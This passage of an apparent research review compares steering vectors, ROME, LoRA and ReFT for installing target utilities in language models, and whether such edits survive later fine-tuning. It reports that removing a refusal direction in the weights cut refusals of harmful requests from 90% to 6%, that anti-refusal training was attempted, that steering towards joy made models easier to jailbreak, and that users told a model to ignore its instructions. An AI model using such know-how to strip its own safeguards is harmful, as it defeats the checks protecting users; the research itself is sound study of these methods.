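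*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) borrows this choice of positions for steering vectors. Its vector acts only on a few prompt tokens, but it still affects the whole answer because later tokens draw on the keys and values that the model stored for the prompt. On AxBench, a benchmark that asks models to work a given concept into their answers, Bao and colleagues report better results than with vectors added to every token. Editing only the prompt tokens' activations is enough for one-letter answers. However, an open answer can introduce outcomes that the prompt never mentioned, and the edit doesn't act on the tokens for those outcomes.

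The tests in *ReFT* cover reasoning, instruction-following and language understanding, not preferences. A developer could train the same function on target utilities by using a citizen assembly's vote shares in the loss, as in supervised fine-tuning.

### Solving for a weight edit

A rank-one weight edit needs no extra code at inference time and acts on every token. The developer still has to find its two vectors, and can do so in three ways. One is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It changes one fact at a time, such as the city a model associates with the Space Needle.

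Meng and colleagues treat an MLP's down-projection W as a memory. The vector that enters it is a key k, and the vector that leaves it is a value v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first compute the key by averaging the inputs to W at the last token of "Space Needle", with 50 short random texts in front of it. Gradient descent then finds an output vector v that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, they compute the new matrix directly:

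W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (k·C⁻¹k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key, the edit adds a multiple of v − Wk to the output, in proportion to that key's dot product with C⁻¹k. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it limits the edit's effect on common inputs. Suppose keys have two uncorrelated entries with mean squares of 4 and 1, and the chosen key is (1, 1). Scaling C⁻¹k so that its dot product with k is 1 gives (0.2, 0.8), so a key of (1, 0) receives 20% of the change. Without C, it would receive 50%.

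Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using false facts to which it had assigned low probability. After the edit, the new fact was more likely than the old one in 100% of direct prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was more likely than the new one in 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100% on direct prompts, but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

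"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to retrain them. A single fact may need two edits, since changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

### Learning the edit from examples

Rank-one LoRA learns both vectors by gradient descent, using the same kind of data as other fine-tuning. For target utilities, the data could be thousands of forced-choice questions with target probabilities, and the edit has to fit all of them together.

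Restricting the rank to one also makes the edit easier to inspect. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) explains that a higher-rank LoRA can produce the same change through many different pairs of matrices, so its individual rows have no fixed meaning. At rank one, the two vectors are fixed apart from their scale and sign. A researcher could run 500 outcomes through the edited model and record the row vector's response to each. If the edit writes along a single value direction, those 500 numbers show how far it raises or lowers each outcome's value. But one pair of vectors represents everything the training changed in that matrix, so the row vector's response usually mixes several concepts.

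Researchers often train many rank-one edits rather than one. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) adapted every projection matrix in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for a total of 448 edits, and recovered most of the improvement in reasoning that full fine-tuning produced. This is good evidence that small edits can bring out an ability, but it took hundreds of them, and the target was reasoning rather than utilities.

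### Writing a steering direction into the weights

The third route starts from a direction d of length 1, which the developer has already found by comparing activations. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, describe the edit as

W′ = W + a·d·dᵀ·W

Let z be the input to W and Wz its original output. The product dᵀWz measures how much of the direction d that output already contains. The edit adds a(dᵀWz)d to the output. A positive a amplifies the direction, a negative a weakens it, and a = −1 removes it. This is a rank-one edit with column vector d and row vector Wᵀd, up to the factor a. The edit cannot create a new feature, because it adds nothing when the output contains none of d.

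A constant steering vector can't go into the matrix W, because doubling the input to W doubles its output, while a constant stays the same for every input. The vector needs a bias term instead. Many current models, including Llama, have no bias in their down-projections, so the developer would have to add one.

Amplifying the utility read-out only makes the existing preferences stronger. In the toy model, d = (1, 0) and a = 2 turn the utilities 2, 1 and 0 into 6, 3 and 0. A direction that mixes in another feature can reorder the preferences. With d = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 2, the utilities become 3.44, 4.6 and 0.96, which puts y first. But the same vector d determines both what the edit responds to and what it adds, so the developer has less freedom than with rank-one LoRA.

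Glass and colleagues edited directions in the weights of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Weakening or removing a refusal direction in the matrices that write to the residual stream cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 6% on average. Amplifying a brevity direction shortened answers from 108 to 61 tokens. The test prompts for brevity already asked for a very brief summary, so the feature was presumably active before the edit amplified it. In early trials, applying a = 1 in every layer produced degenerate text, so they had to tune a separate strength for each layer.

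In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) go further and choose a separate edit strength for each attention head and MLP neuron. They measure how closely a component's average output aligns with the steering vector, then strengthen components that support it, weaken those that oppose it, and leave weakly aligned ones unchanged. At equal task competence, they report results 17.2% better for safety and 9.8% better for truthfulness than the best steering method they tested.

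Setting a separate strength for each head could also help produce a target ranking. Suppose one head contributes 3 to the utility of x and 1 to that of y, while another contributes 0 and 1, for totals of 3 and 2. Halving the first head's contributions and doubling the second's changes the totals to 1.5 and 2.5, which ranks y above x. Sun and colleagues set the strengths by alignment with a single vector, but a developer with target utilities would have to choose strengths that fit the target ranking.

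| Route | What the edit adds | What triggers it | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | the difference between the desired and current output | inputs similar to one chosen key | one case to change |
| Rank-one LoRA | a learned vector | a learned pattern | a set of training examples |
| Written-in direction | more or less of d | inputs that already produce d | a steering direction |

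### Editing moral judgements

The closest evidence on whether such edits can change values comes from moral judgements, although these are not utilities. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 edits, each linking an action to an unusual judgement. One changes "cheating on an exam" from an example of dishonesty to an example of creativity. The edits cover duty-based ethics, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism, with 30 broad actions, such as telling the truth, and 300 more specific ones for each.

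Ripa and Davies edited GPT-2 XL, usually one judgement at a time, and tested it on the original wording and two kinds of paraphrase. One kind rewords the action, for example to "bending the rules during an exam". The other rewords only the link between action and judgement, for example from "demonstrates" to "exemplifies". The table gives average scores for the specific actions, where 1 means the new judgement was always the model's top prediction.

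| Method | Edited case | Reworded action | Reworded link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MEMIT, 300 edits at once | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

ROME scores low on reworded actions because its key comes from the last token of the action phrase, so a different phrase produces a different key and may barely trigger the edit. Facts about the Space Needle avoid this problem because almost any question about it includes its name. Outcomes have no names, so "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" can become "a tenth fewer people live in poverty", with hardly a word in common. For target utilities, the 0.27 score is therefore more relevant than the 96.4% that Meng and colleagues found for facts. A test that repeated the exact wording of each outcome would not reveal this weakness.

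On the broad actions, ROME's score for reworded actions rose from 0.30 in GPT-2 XL to 0.47 in the larger Llama-2-7B, while its score for reworded links slipped from 0.83 to 0.81. Ripa and Davies suggest that larger models may generalise edits better across both kinds of paraphrase, but only the score for reworded actions improved here.

Ripa and Davies also tested related actions that should have kept their original judgement. For example, after an edit that made stealing from a store an act of "social rebellion", the model should still call insider trading criminal. The average change in probability was at most 0.003 for every method, but this measure may miss large relative changes. If a word's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, it becomes ten times as likely but changes by only 0.0009, which was LoRA's average. Ripa and Davies themselves call their test of side effects limited, and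 they didn't test unrelated abilities, such as factual knowledge or fluent writing.

Ripa and Davies found that, before editing, the old and new judgements were about equally probable for care ethics and virtue ethics. In those cases, the edit may not have overturned a judgement. It might only have taught the model a word where it had no strong prediction, so replacing a firm ranking could be harder.

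### Editing ethical behaviour

For *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,001 moral scenarios from existing datasets. Some ask for a judgement and others for a choice of action, such as whether a student shares credit for a group project or exaggerates their own part in it. They edited models towards kind or harmful answers using ROME, restricted fine-tuning and in-context editing, which only adds an instruction to the prompt.

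ROME and restricted fine-tuning were the most reliable methods both for improving the models' behaviour and for making it worse. In-context editing gave limited gains in improving behaviour, although on closed models it worked much better for improving behaviour than for worsening it. Success at improving behaviour is weaker evidence that a method could install an arbitrary target, because developers have already trained these models to behave well. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the edits held under rewordings of the edited scenario.

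They did test other scenarios and found that one edit could change a model's moral accuracy across a whole dataset. This contradicts the usual aim of model editing, repeated in their own formal definition, of changing behaviour only on the edited cases. The spread saves work for a developer who wants a model to be kinder in general, but it makes the target harder to reach when the developer wants to raise the utility of one policy and lower that of a similar one.

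A general shift in moral accuracy also resembles a change in a single trait. The result shows that a weight edit made for one case can change behavior well beyond that case, but it doesn't show that the wider effects would match a chosen ranking.

Unrelated abilities hardly changed. Averaged over five single beneficial edits with ROME, Llama-3-8B's score went from 62.2% to 61.0% on yes/no questions, from 33.0% to 33.1% on general knowledge, and from 85.2% to 84.5% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its score on school mathematics fell from 99.6% to 99.4%, but both numbers are surprisingly high for a model of this size told to answer without explanation. The scoring may have been too lenient to detect damage.

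### One edit or hundreds?

An edit for one moral judgement makes a particular word likely after a particular phrase. It can't install a utility function on its own, because it doesn't specify how that action compares with 499 other outcomes. A developer could adapt ROME by computing a separate key and output vector for each outcome. The key would come from the outcome's last token, and gradient descent would optimise the output vector to give the target probabilities when the model compares that outcome with many others. The loss would also have to change, because the original one pushes the probability of the new answer towards 1.

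If we made 500 such edits one after another, they would interfere with each other. Suppose the keys for x and y each have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, and we want to raise x's utility by 1 and lower y's by 1. Ignore the correction for common inputs. The first edit adds 1 to x and, because the keys are similar, 0.6 to y. The second edit must therefore subtract 1.6 from y, which also subtracts 0.96 from x. y ends up down by 1 as intended, but x is up by only 0.04.

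Solving for both changes together avoids this. A row vector equal to 2.5 times the difference between the two keys gives exactly +1 and −1. It has to be more than twice as long as the one for a single edit, which increases its effect on other inputs. If the two keys had a dot product of 0.99, it would have to be about fourteen times as long as the one for a single edit.

If hundreds of rank-one edits all write along the same value direction, they share a column vector and their row vectors add up, so the total is a single rank-one edit. This matches the earlier result that one such edit can reach any linear target when the model has a single read-out. ROME wouldn't produce this edit by itself because it computes a new output vector for each case. With 500 different output vectors, the combined change to one down-projection in Llama-3.1-8B could have rank 500 and take 9.2 million numbers to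 specify, compared with 18,432 for the shared version. Rank-one LoRA uses a shared direction in each matrix from the start and fits all the comparisons together, so it seems the more natural choice for a whole ranking.

The only available evidence on making many edits at once is encouraging but indirect. Ripa and Davies used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that solves for many edits together. With 300 simultaneous edits, MEMIT scored 0.93 on the edited cases, compared with 1.00 for separate ROME edits, and the two methods had almost the same paraphrase scores. With the 30 broad actions, MEMIT scored 0.86 on the edited cases, so interference did not obviously grow with the number of edits. However, the two sets contain different actions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of edits.

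These edits were also unlikely to conflict, because each was meant to produce its own word after its own phrase, and it succeeded if that word became the most likely one. In a ranking, the size of every change matters. An edit that is 0.2 too strong does no harm if the aim is to make "creativity" the most likely word, but it can reverse the order of two outcomes whose target utilities are only 0.1 apart.

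## How accurately the methods reach a target, and what they damage

MEMIT scored 0.93 on moral judgements, and the citizen-assembly fine-tuning reached 90.6% agreement. The models, targets and scoring rules all differ, so comparing these numbers reveals little about the methods. Testing whether one form of edit is more accurate than another requires experiments that change only the form. A few studies come close, but none of them targets utilities.

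### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare the edits fairly, researchers would train each one on the same model, with the same target utilities, training questions and loss, and apply it at the same layer and tokens. They would then give all the edited models the same test questions, including some about outcomes that did not appear in training.

Training settings are an exception, because each form needs its own. A learning rate that suits a single vector may ruin a model when applied to 58.7 million weights. A fair comparison gives every form the same number of attempts to find suitable settings.

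Researchers should also use the same rule to choose the strength of every edit, based on questions outside the final test. Suppose method A reaches 90% agreement with the target and loses 5 points on a knowledge benchmark, while method B reaches 80% and loses 1 point. These numbers alone don't show which method is better, because A at a lower strength might also reach 80% and lose only half a point.

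### Separating preference from task competence

Xu and colleagues came closest to varying only the form of intervention. They trained steering vectors, LoRA and local fine-tuning on the same examples with the same losses, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B. Their targets included psychopathy, a classification task with 500 training and 100 test questions; power-seeking, with 500 training and 200 test questions, all open-ended; and ten AxBench concepts, each with 64 training and 8 test examples.

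The match isn't perfect, because only the vectors act directly on the residual stream. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so even a constant added to that output would have a different effect from the same constant added directly to the stream.

Xu and colleagues score each edit on preference and task competence (which they call "utility"). They measure both using a question with two answers, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer over the second. Competence is the log-odds that the model gives either answer rather than anything else.

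For example, suppose a model answers "A" with probability 0.60 and "B" with probability 0.30, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Its preference for A is log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69 and its competence is log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. If steering changes the two probabilities to 0.35 and 0.05, preference rises to 1.95 and competence drops to −0.41. The model now favours A over B by seven to one, but it writes something other than "A" or "B" 60% of the time.

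The measure suits one-letter answers better than long ones. If each token of a 50-token review has a probability of 0.5, the whole review has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, however good the model is at writing reviews. Xu and colleagues give the option of averaging the loss over tokens. But two answers that each have an average per-token probability of 0.6 would then add up to 1.2, and the competence formula is undefined for totals above 1.

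### What happens as the strength rises

With steering vectors, LoRA and local fine-tuning, preference rose almost linearly at low strengths and levelled off at higher ones. Competence was highest near zero strength and fell as strength moved away from zero in either direction.

Xu and colleagues describe the curves with two formulas:

preference log-odds = (αm + β)D(m) + b

competence log-odds = γD(m) + c

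m is the strength, and α measures how well the edit lines up with the trait. The factor D(m) is close to 1 at low strengths and shrinks as the edit pushes activations out of their normal range. The other letters are constants.

For example, if D(m) = 1/(1 + m²/100), α = 0.5, γ = 4 and the other constants are zero, preference is 2.0 at a strength of 5, 2.5 at 10 and 2.0 again at 20, while competence falls from 3.2 to 2.0 to 0.8. The chance of a valid answer is therefore 96% at a strength of 5 and 69% at 20, even though preference is the same. An operator who tested only the higher strength would blame the method for damage that the lower strength avoids.

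These formulas fit the measured curves closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most cases. This is limited support for the explanation, because the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters and could fit many smooth curves.

A harder test fitted the formulas on training questions and used them to predict the curves on test questions. For trained vectors, the preference R² stayed between 0.65 and 0.98. For local fine-tuning on the AxBench concepts, it was negative in all four cases and as low as −12, so predicting the average every time would have been more accurate. With eight test examples per concept, these figures are noisy, but the pattern makes sense because a weight edit can affect new questions differently from training questions. A developer should therefore check the strength of a weight edit on outcomes outside the training set.

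### Three forms of edit on the same examples

The table gives the results of training with the ordinary next-token loss. In each cell, Gemma's score comes before Qwen's.

| Edit | Psychopathy (accuracy, %) | Power-seeking (0–4) | AxBench concepts (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 50 | 1.87 / 2.24 | 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Untrained vector | 53 / 55 | 2.95 / 3.17 | 1.06 / 1.00 |
| Trained vector | 97 / 97 | 3.30 / 3.58 | 1.45 / 1.58 |
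| LoRA | 100 / 99 | 3.41 / 3.05 | 1.52 / 1.32 |
| Local fine-tuning | 100 / 97 | 3.50 / 3.53 | 1.45 / 1.13 |

The largest gap by far is between the untrained vector, which is a difference of average activations, and the trained one. Training added 44 points on psychopathy in Gemma and 42 in Qwen. The three trained forms scored within three points of each other, a difference of at most three answers on this test.

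A constant vector therefore gives up little when the target is a single trait, as the toy model suggests.

For the AxBench column, another language model rated each answer on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. In Qwen, local fine-tuning scored 1.54 for including the concept, almost the same as the vector's 1.58, but its combined score was much lower. Most of the difference must come from worse instruction-following or fluency, damage that the concept rating alone doesn't show.

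The choice of loss also mattered. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with RePS, a loss from Wu, Yu and colleagues' (2025) *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, and their own loss, SPLIT. In Qwen, the vector had the highest combined AxBench score with all three losses. In Gemma, LoRA scored highest with the next-token loss and RePS, while the vector led by less than 0.01 with SPLIT.

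A loss modelled on Cao and colleagues' bi-directional preference optimisation did much worse on two of the three targets. Gemma's power-seeking score ended between 1.87 and 1.93 for all three forms, about where it began, although psychopathy accuracy reached 91% to 99%. An experiment with only this loss and the power-seeking target would have shown no difference between the forms, because none of them worked.

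A developer could adapt this experiment to target utilities with a small change. SPLIT's loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy losses for the two answers, plus a penalty whenever the preference log-odds fall below a set margin. For one-letter answers, if the weights are the vote shares, the weighted sum is exactly the loss that Mazeika and colleagues used for their citizen assembly. The developer would need to let the weights vary between questions and drop the margin penalty, which would otherwise keep pushing close choices towards a decisive answer.

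### When the strength depends on the input

LoRA differs from a steering vector in more than one way, because it learns its own direction and also varies its effect with the input. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, separate the two. In each layer, their method replaces the activation h with

h + (c·h + c₀)d

The direction d comes from a probe and stays fixed. Training finds c and c₀, which set the strength for each activation. This is a rank-one edit plus a constant. If c is zero, it becomes an ordinary steering vector with one trained strength per layer, so Hsu and colleagues could compare the two versions using the same direction, data and loss.

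The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They covered 11 behaviours, including solving maths problems step by step, answering programming questions in C++ and refusing unsafe requests. The prompts didn't mention the behaviour. Training used ten example answers per behaviour, and testing used 50 prompts.

Average accuracy across the four models ranged from 58.9% to 88.0% when the strength depended on the input, and from 36.1% to 54.3% when it was one trained constant per layer, a gap of 23 to 37 points. Some of this gap is due to how the constants were found. When Hsu and colleagues searched for a single constant by generating answers and scoring them, accuracy rose to between 51.3% and 74.4%.

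Varying the strength with the input hardly improved on that better constant for simple changes of tone. It averaged 87.5% for positive sentiment, against 86.0% for the constant, and did slightly worse for elaborate vocabulary. But on step-by-step maths it scored 76%, against 42% for the constant.

Another of their experiments is closer to what a ranking requires. The model had to return two edited versions of a document and an exact copy in one structured answer. In one variant, the first version had to be negative in tone and the second positive. No constant strength did well on both, because the sign that helped one version hurt the other. The input-dependent edit did well on both with the same direction, and it copied the document almost perfectly. However, this edit only had to distinguish the parts of the answer, whereas target utilities would require it to determine which outcome to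 raise and by how much.

### Does a higher rank help?

Hsu and colleagues also trained ReFT and LoRA at ranks 1, 4 and 8 on the same ten examples. They used the DiReFT variant of ReFT, applied to every token after every layer, and applied LoRA to the down-projections. To measure damage, they trained a model for one behaviour, then explicitly prompted both it and the original model for each of the 11 behaviours and compared the two.

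The table averages their results over the four models. The accuracy column covers 10 of the 11 behaviours, leaving out anti-refusal (complying with harmful requests). The last three columns give the average change across all 11, in percentage points.

| Method and rank | Accuracy on the trained behaviour | Change after training for maths | Change after training for refusal | Change after training for anti-refusal |
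|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT, rank 1 | 75.1% | −6.9 | −27.3 | −53.0 |
| ReFT, rank 4 | 68.9% | −6.9 | −13.8 | −64.8 |
| ReFT, rank 8 | 68.6% | −6.5 | −12.9 | −55.2 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 75.5% | −3.0 | −19.6 | −58.9 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 77.5% | −3.3 | −14.1 | −57.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 75.5% | −3.3 | −15.0 | −58.2 |

Higher rank did not consistently improve accuracy. With ReFT, raising the rank from 1 to 8 increased accuracy from 76.8% to 80.1% in Qwen but reduced it from 84.9% to 64.2% in the largest Llama model. LoRA was most accurate at rank 4 in three models and least accurate at rank 4 in the fourth. Hsu and colleagues also used a learning rate three times as high at rank 1 as at ranks 4 and 8, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of rank. The lower learning rate may explain why the higher ranks did less damage when the target was refusal.

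The anti-refusal results look more like failed training than a normal side effect of the methods. At rank 1, ReFT and LoRA succeeded on at most 2% of the harmful requests, and both lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on ordinary instructions by 97 points. Steering with a constant vector raised compliance by 32 to 65 points in the same test. The average change over all 11 behaviours ranged from −9.6 to +3.5 points. A drop isn't always damage. Hsu and colleagues point out that a model trained to refuse unsafe requests may rightly refuse to summarise adult content.

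Ten examples are also far too few to specify much of a target over 500 outcomes. With ten, the input-dependent method averaged 79% over the 11 behaviours and the four models, compared with 69% for rank-one LoRA and 68% for rank-one ReFT. With 100, the averages were 83%, 85% and 82%, in the same order. The input-dependent method's lead with ten examples was probably due in large part to its probe, for which Hsu and colleagues used up to 200 extra labelled prompts. At rank one, DiReFT makes the same kind of edit but has to learn the direction from the example answers. A developer with as much data as the citizen-assembly experiment used has less reason to fix the direction in advance.

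### Results that reverse with model size

Wu and colleagues chose training settings and edit strength more carefully than the other studies. They compared three losses on steering vectors, rank-4 LoRA and rank-4 LoReFT, and gave every combination the same number of tuning runs, 72 for each of the smaller models and 168 for each of the larger ones. For each AxBench concept, they chose the strength on five instructions and tested it on another five. But the vector acted at one layer and the other two edits at four, so the comparison varied the number of layers as well as the form of the edit.

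RePS, the loss they propose, trains the model to make an answer with the concept more likely than one without it. It gives extra weight to answers that are improbable under the unedited model. Unlike the loss of Cao and colleagues, it doesn't constrain the edited model to stay close to the original. The table shows the combined AxBench scores after RePS training. For each of the smaller models, the score is an average over two sets of concepts.

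| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |

The columns use different concepts and answer lengths, so only the order within each column is informative. The vector was the weakest of the three forms of edit in the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, and the strongest in the two largest, so testing only Gemma-2-2B would have led to the opposite conclusion.

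Wu and colleagues suggest that a more exhaustive search for settings might improve LoRA and LoReFT. Answer length could also have affected the results, at least for LoReFT, which edits only the prompt tokens. The maximum answer length rose from 128 tokens for the Gemma-2 models to 768 for the Gemma-3 models, so the effect of LoReFT's edits may have faded as the answer went on.

The original AxBench results, which Wu and colleagues reprint, show the same gap between trained and untrained edits as the psychopathy results. On the two Gemma-2 models, untrained difference-of-means vectors scored 0.16 to 0.32, while LoReFT, which is trained, scored 0.70 to 0.78.

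RePS is poorly suited to producing exact choice probabilities because, like the loss of Cao and colleagues, it rewards making one answer ever more likely.

### Prompts do better on concepts

In three of the four models, asking for the concept in a prompt beat every edit. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. It tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, most of them with 500 concepts, and measured how clearly the concept came through and the side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks.

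They also varied the strength of each adjustable method and plotted the full trade-off between effect and damage, so the comparison does not depend on arbitrarily chosen strengths. In both models, whenever an activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt, it also caused more side effects overall. One of the strongest methods steers every layer along a trained direction, with a strength that depends on the activation. In Gemma-2-9B it raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures.

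That loss combines several kinds of damage, so two edits with the same score could harm different abilities. Yang and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, fewer than for the other methods. They also tried prompts in four languages other than English. The answers often still expressed the concepts but became less fluent and less relevant to the instruction, so a test in one language can miss some of the damage.

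None of this shows that a prompt would install target utilities better than an edit. One sentence can describe a concept such as apple trees but not 500 target utilities, and in the experiment by Mahajan and colleagues, even prompting with a ranking of 16 values often backfired. Prompts are also easier to override. Wu and colleagues found that when users told Gemma-3-12B to ignore its instructions, a steering vector scored 0.87 at suppressing unwanted concepts, while a prompt scored 0.43.

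### Damage that depends on the question

The same edit can look like a success or a failure depending on the format of the test. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak et al., 2025) steered models towards emotions and personality traits. The table shows some of its emotion results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Free text" is the share of open answers that expressed the intended emotion, and "self-report" is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model named that emotion as its own. The last two columns are ratings from 1 to 5.

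| Method | Free text | Self-report | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Vector in all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The training data differ between methods, so this isn't a matched comparison, but the numbers within each row come from one edited model. Applying the vector in all layers produced the most emotional and least coherent text. It also did badly on self-report, so a developer who used only multiple-choice questions would have concluded that it had hardly worked. Supervised fine-tuning shows a similar gap between emotional text and self-report, but without the loss of fluency.

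The pattern was reversed for personality. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire about extraversion but poorly on described situations and writing style. Forced-choice questions can therefore overstate or understate an edit's success, so a developer can't correct for this by always adjusting in the same direction.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found side effects that a fluency check would have missed. Steering towards joy made models easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse restricted requests. Steering towards anger made their language more toxic but slightly improved their protection of private information. Steering towards even one pleasant emotion can weaken safety behaviour, so a developer who changes the utilities of hundreds of outcomes should test safety as well as competence.

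### The nearest evidence for each method

The table below lists the closest available test of each method. Only the two rows for supervised fine-tuning fully concern target utilities. The row for steering two options in opposite directions concerns them in part, and the other rows concern traits, task behaviours or moral judgements. The accuracy column can't be used to rank the methods, because the targets and scores differ from row to row.

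| Method | Nearest target tested | Concerns utilities? | Accuracy | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, opposite signs on two options | Choices between tasks (Gilg and colleagues) | Partly: no target ranking | Favoured task chosen about 99% of the time, or 1% with the signs reversed | About 90% of answers coherent at a somewhat higher strength |
| Steering vector, same for all inputs | Psychopathy (Xu and colleagues) | No | 97% in both models | Task competence falls as strength rises |
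| ReFT, rank one | Ten task behaviours (Hsu and colleagues) | No | 75% on average | Average loss of 7 to 53 points over 11 behaviours, depending on the target |
| Rank-one weight edit, solved directly (ROME) | Single moral judgements (Ripa and Davies) | No | 1.00 on the edited wording, 0.27 on reworded actions | Probabilities for related actions changed by at most 0.003 on average; no test of unrelated abilities |
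| Rank-one weight edit, trained (LoRA) | Ten task behaviours (Hsu and colleagues) | No | 76% on average | Average loss of 3 to 59 points over 11 behaviours, depending on the target |
| Supervised fine-tuning on votes | Utilities over 373 outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues) | Yes | Agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% | Open answers matched the model's own utilities less often (30.0%, down from 36.6%); no competence scores |
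| Supervised fine-tuning on a formula, with LoRA | Two attitudes to risk (Buchanan and Foster) | Yes, for portfolios only | Measured risk aversion within 13% and 2% of the targets | Index of consistency when a worse option is added went from 0.92 to 0.95 and 0.80 |

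## Whether the installed preferences survive later training

All of these tests took place soon after the edit, but people keep changing models afterwards by fine-tuning them for new tasks, merging them with other versions and compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. Each change can affect the edit itself, the behaviour it was meant to produce, or both.

Later training can't erase an inference-time steering vector, because the operator stores it outside the model. But training may change the layers after the point where the vector is added, so the same vector may have a different effect. A LoReFT function has the same weakness.

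*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested this with vectors that improve a model's performance at mathematics. It trained them on one version of a model and applied them to another from the same family, such as the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors still helped in most cases. Mathematics is an easier test than target utilities, though, because a vector that works at half its usual strength still raises the score, while a similar loss of strength would change the choice probabilities.

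A weight edit travels with every copy of the model, but later training changes the same weights.

### Steered behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues tested how well such edits last. They wrote steering directions into five models, then trained all the weights further with either SFT or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. In RLHF, a second model trained on human preferences scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They didn't choose either dataset to undo the edits.

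Their preservation score for the brevity edit is

preservation = (length before steering − length after training) / (length before steering − length after steering)

A score of 1 means that the full effect remains, and 0 means that answers are back to their original length. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering cut the average answer from 169.8 tokens to 85.1, and SFT then cut it to 70.2. The score is the total reduction after SFT divided by the reduction from steering alone, which is 99.6/84.7, or 1.18.

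| Model | Tokens before steering | After steering | After SFT | Preservation after SFT | Preservation after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 0.96 |

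The average score after SFT is 0.73, but no model scored near that. The three Llama models kept the whole effect, SOLAR lost all of it and Qwen lost most of it. Glass and colleagues treat Qwen as an outlier because its answers were short to begin with, which makes its score sensitive to small changes.

Training may shorten answers by itself, so a preservation score above 1 doesn't mean that training strengthened the edit. Glass and colleagues checked this for RLHF by training unsteered models the same way. The unsteered Llama-3.1-8B's answers went from 169.8 tokens to 131.3, while the steered model's ended at 77.4. The gap between them shrank from 84.7 tokens to 53.9, so about 64% of the steering effect was left, even though the preservation score was 1.09. Across all five models, 77% of the effect was left, compared with an average score of 1.03. They didn't report this check for SFT, so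 the steering effect may have shrunk there too, despite the score of 1.18.

Glass and colleagues' other intervention, which reduced refusals, lost 69% of its effect on average under SFT and 2% under RLHF. They warn against comparing SFT and RLHF directly because the datasets and settings differed. The SFT run used a learning rate ten times as high and more than twice as many steps. About 0.1% of its examples (roughly 260) also directly demonstrated refusal, the behaviour the edit had suppressed, whereas RLHF discouraged the edited behaviour only through low scores.

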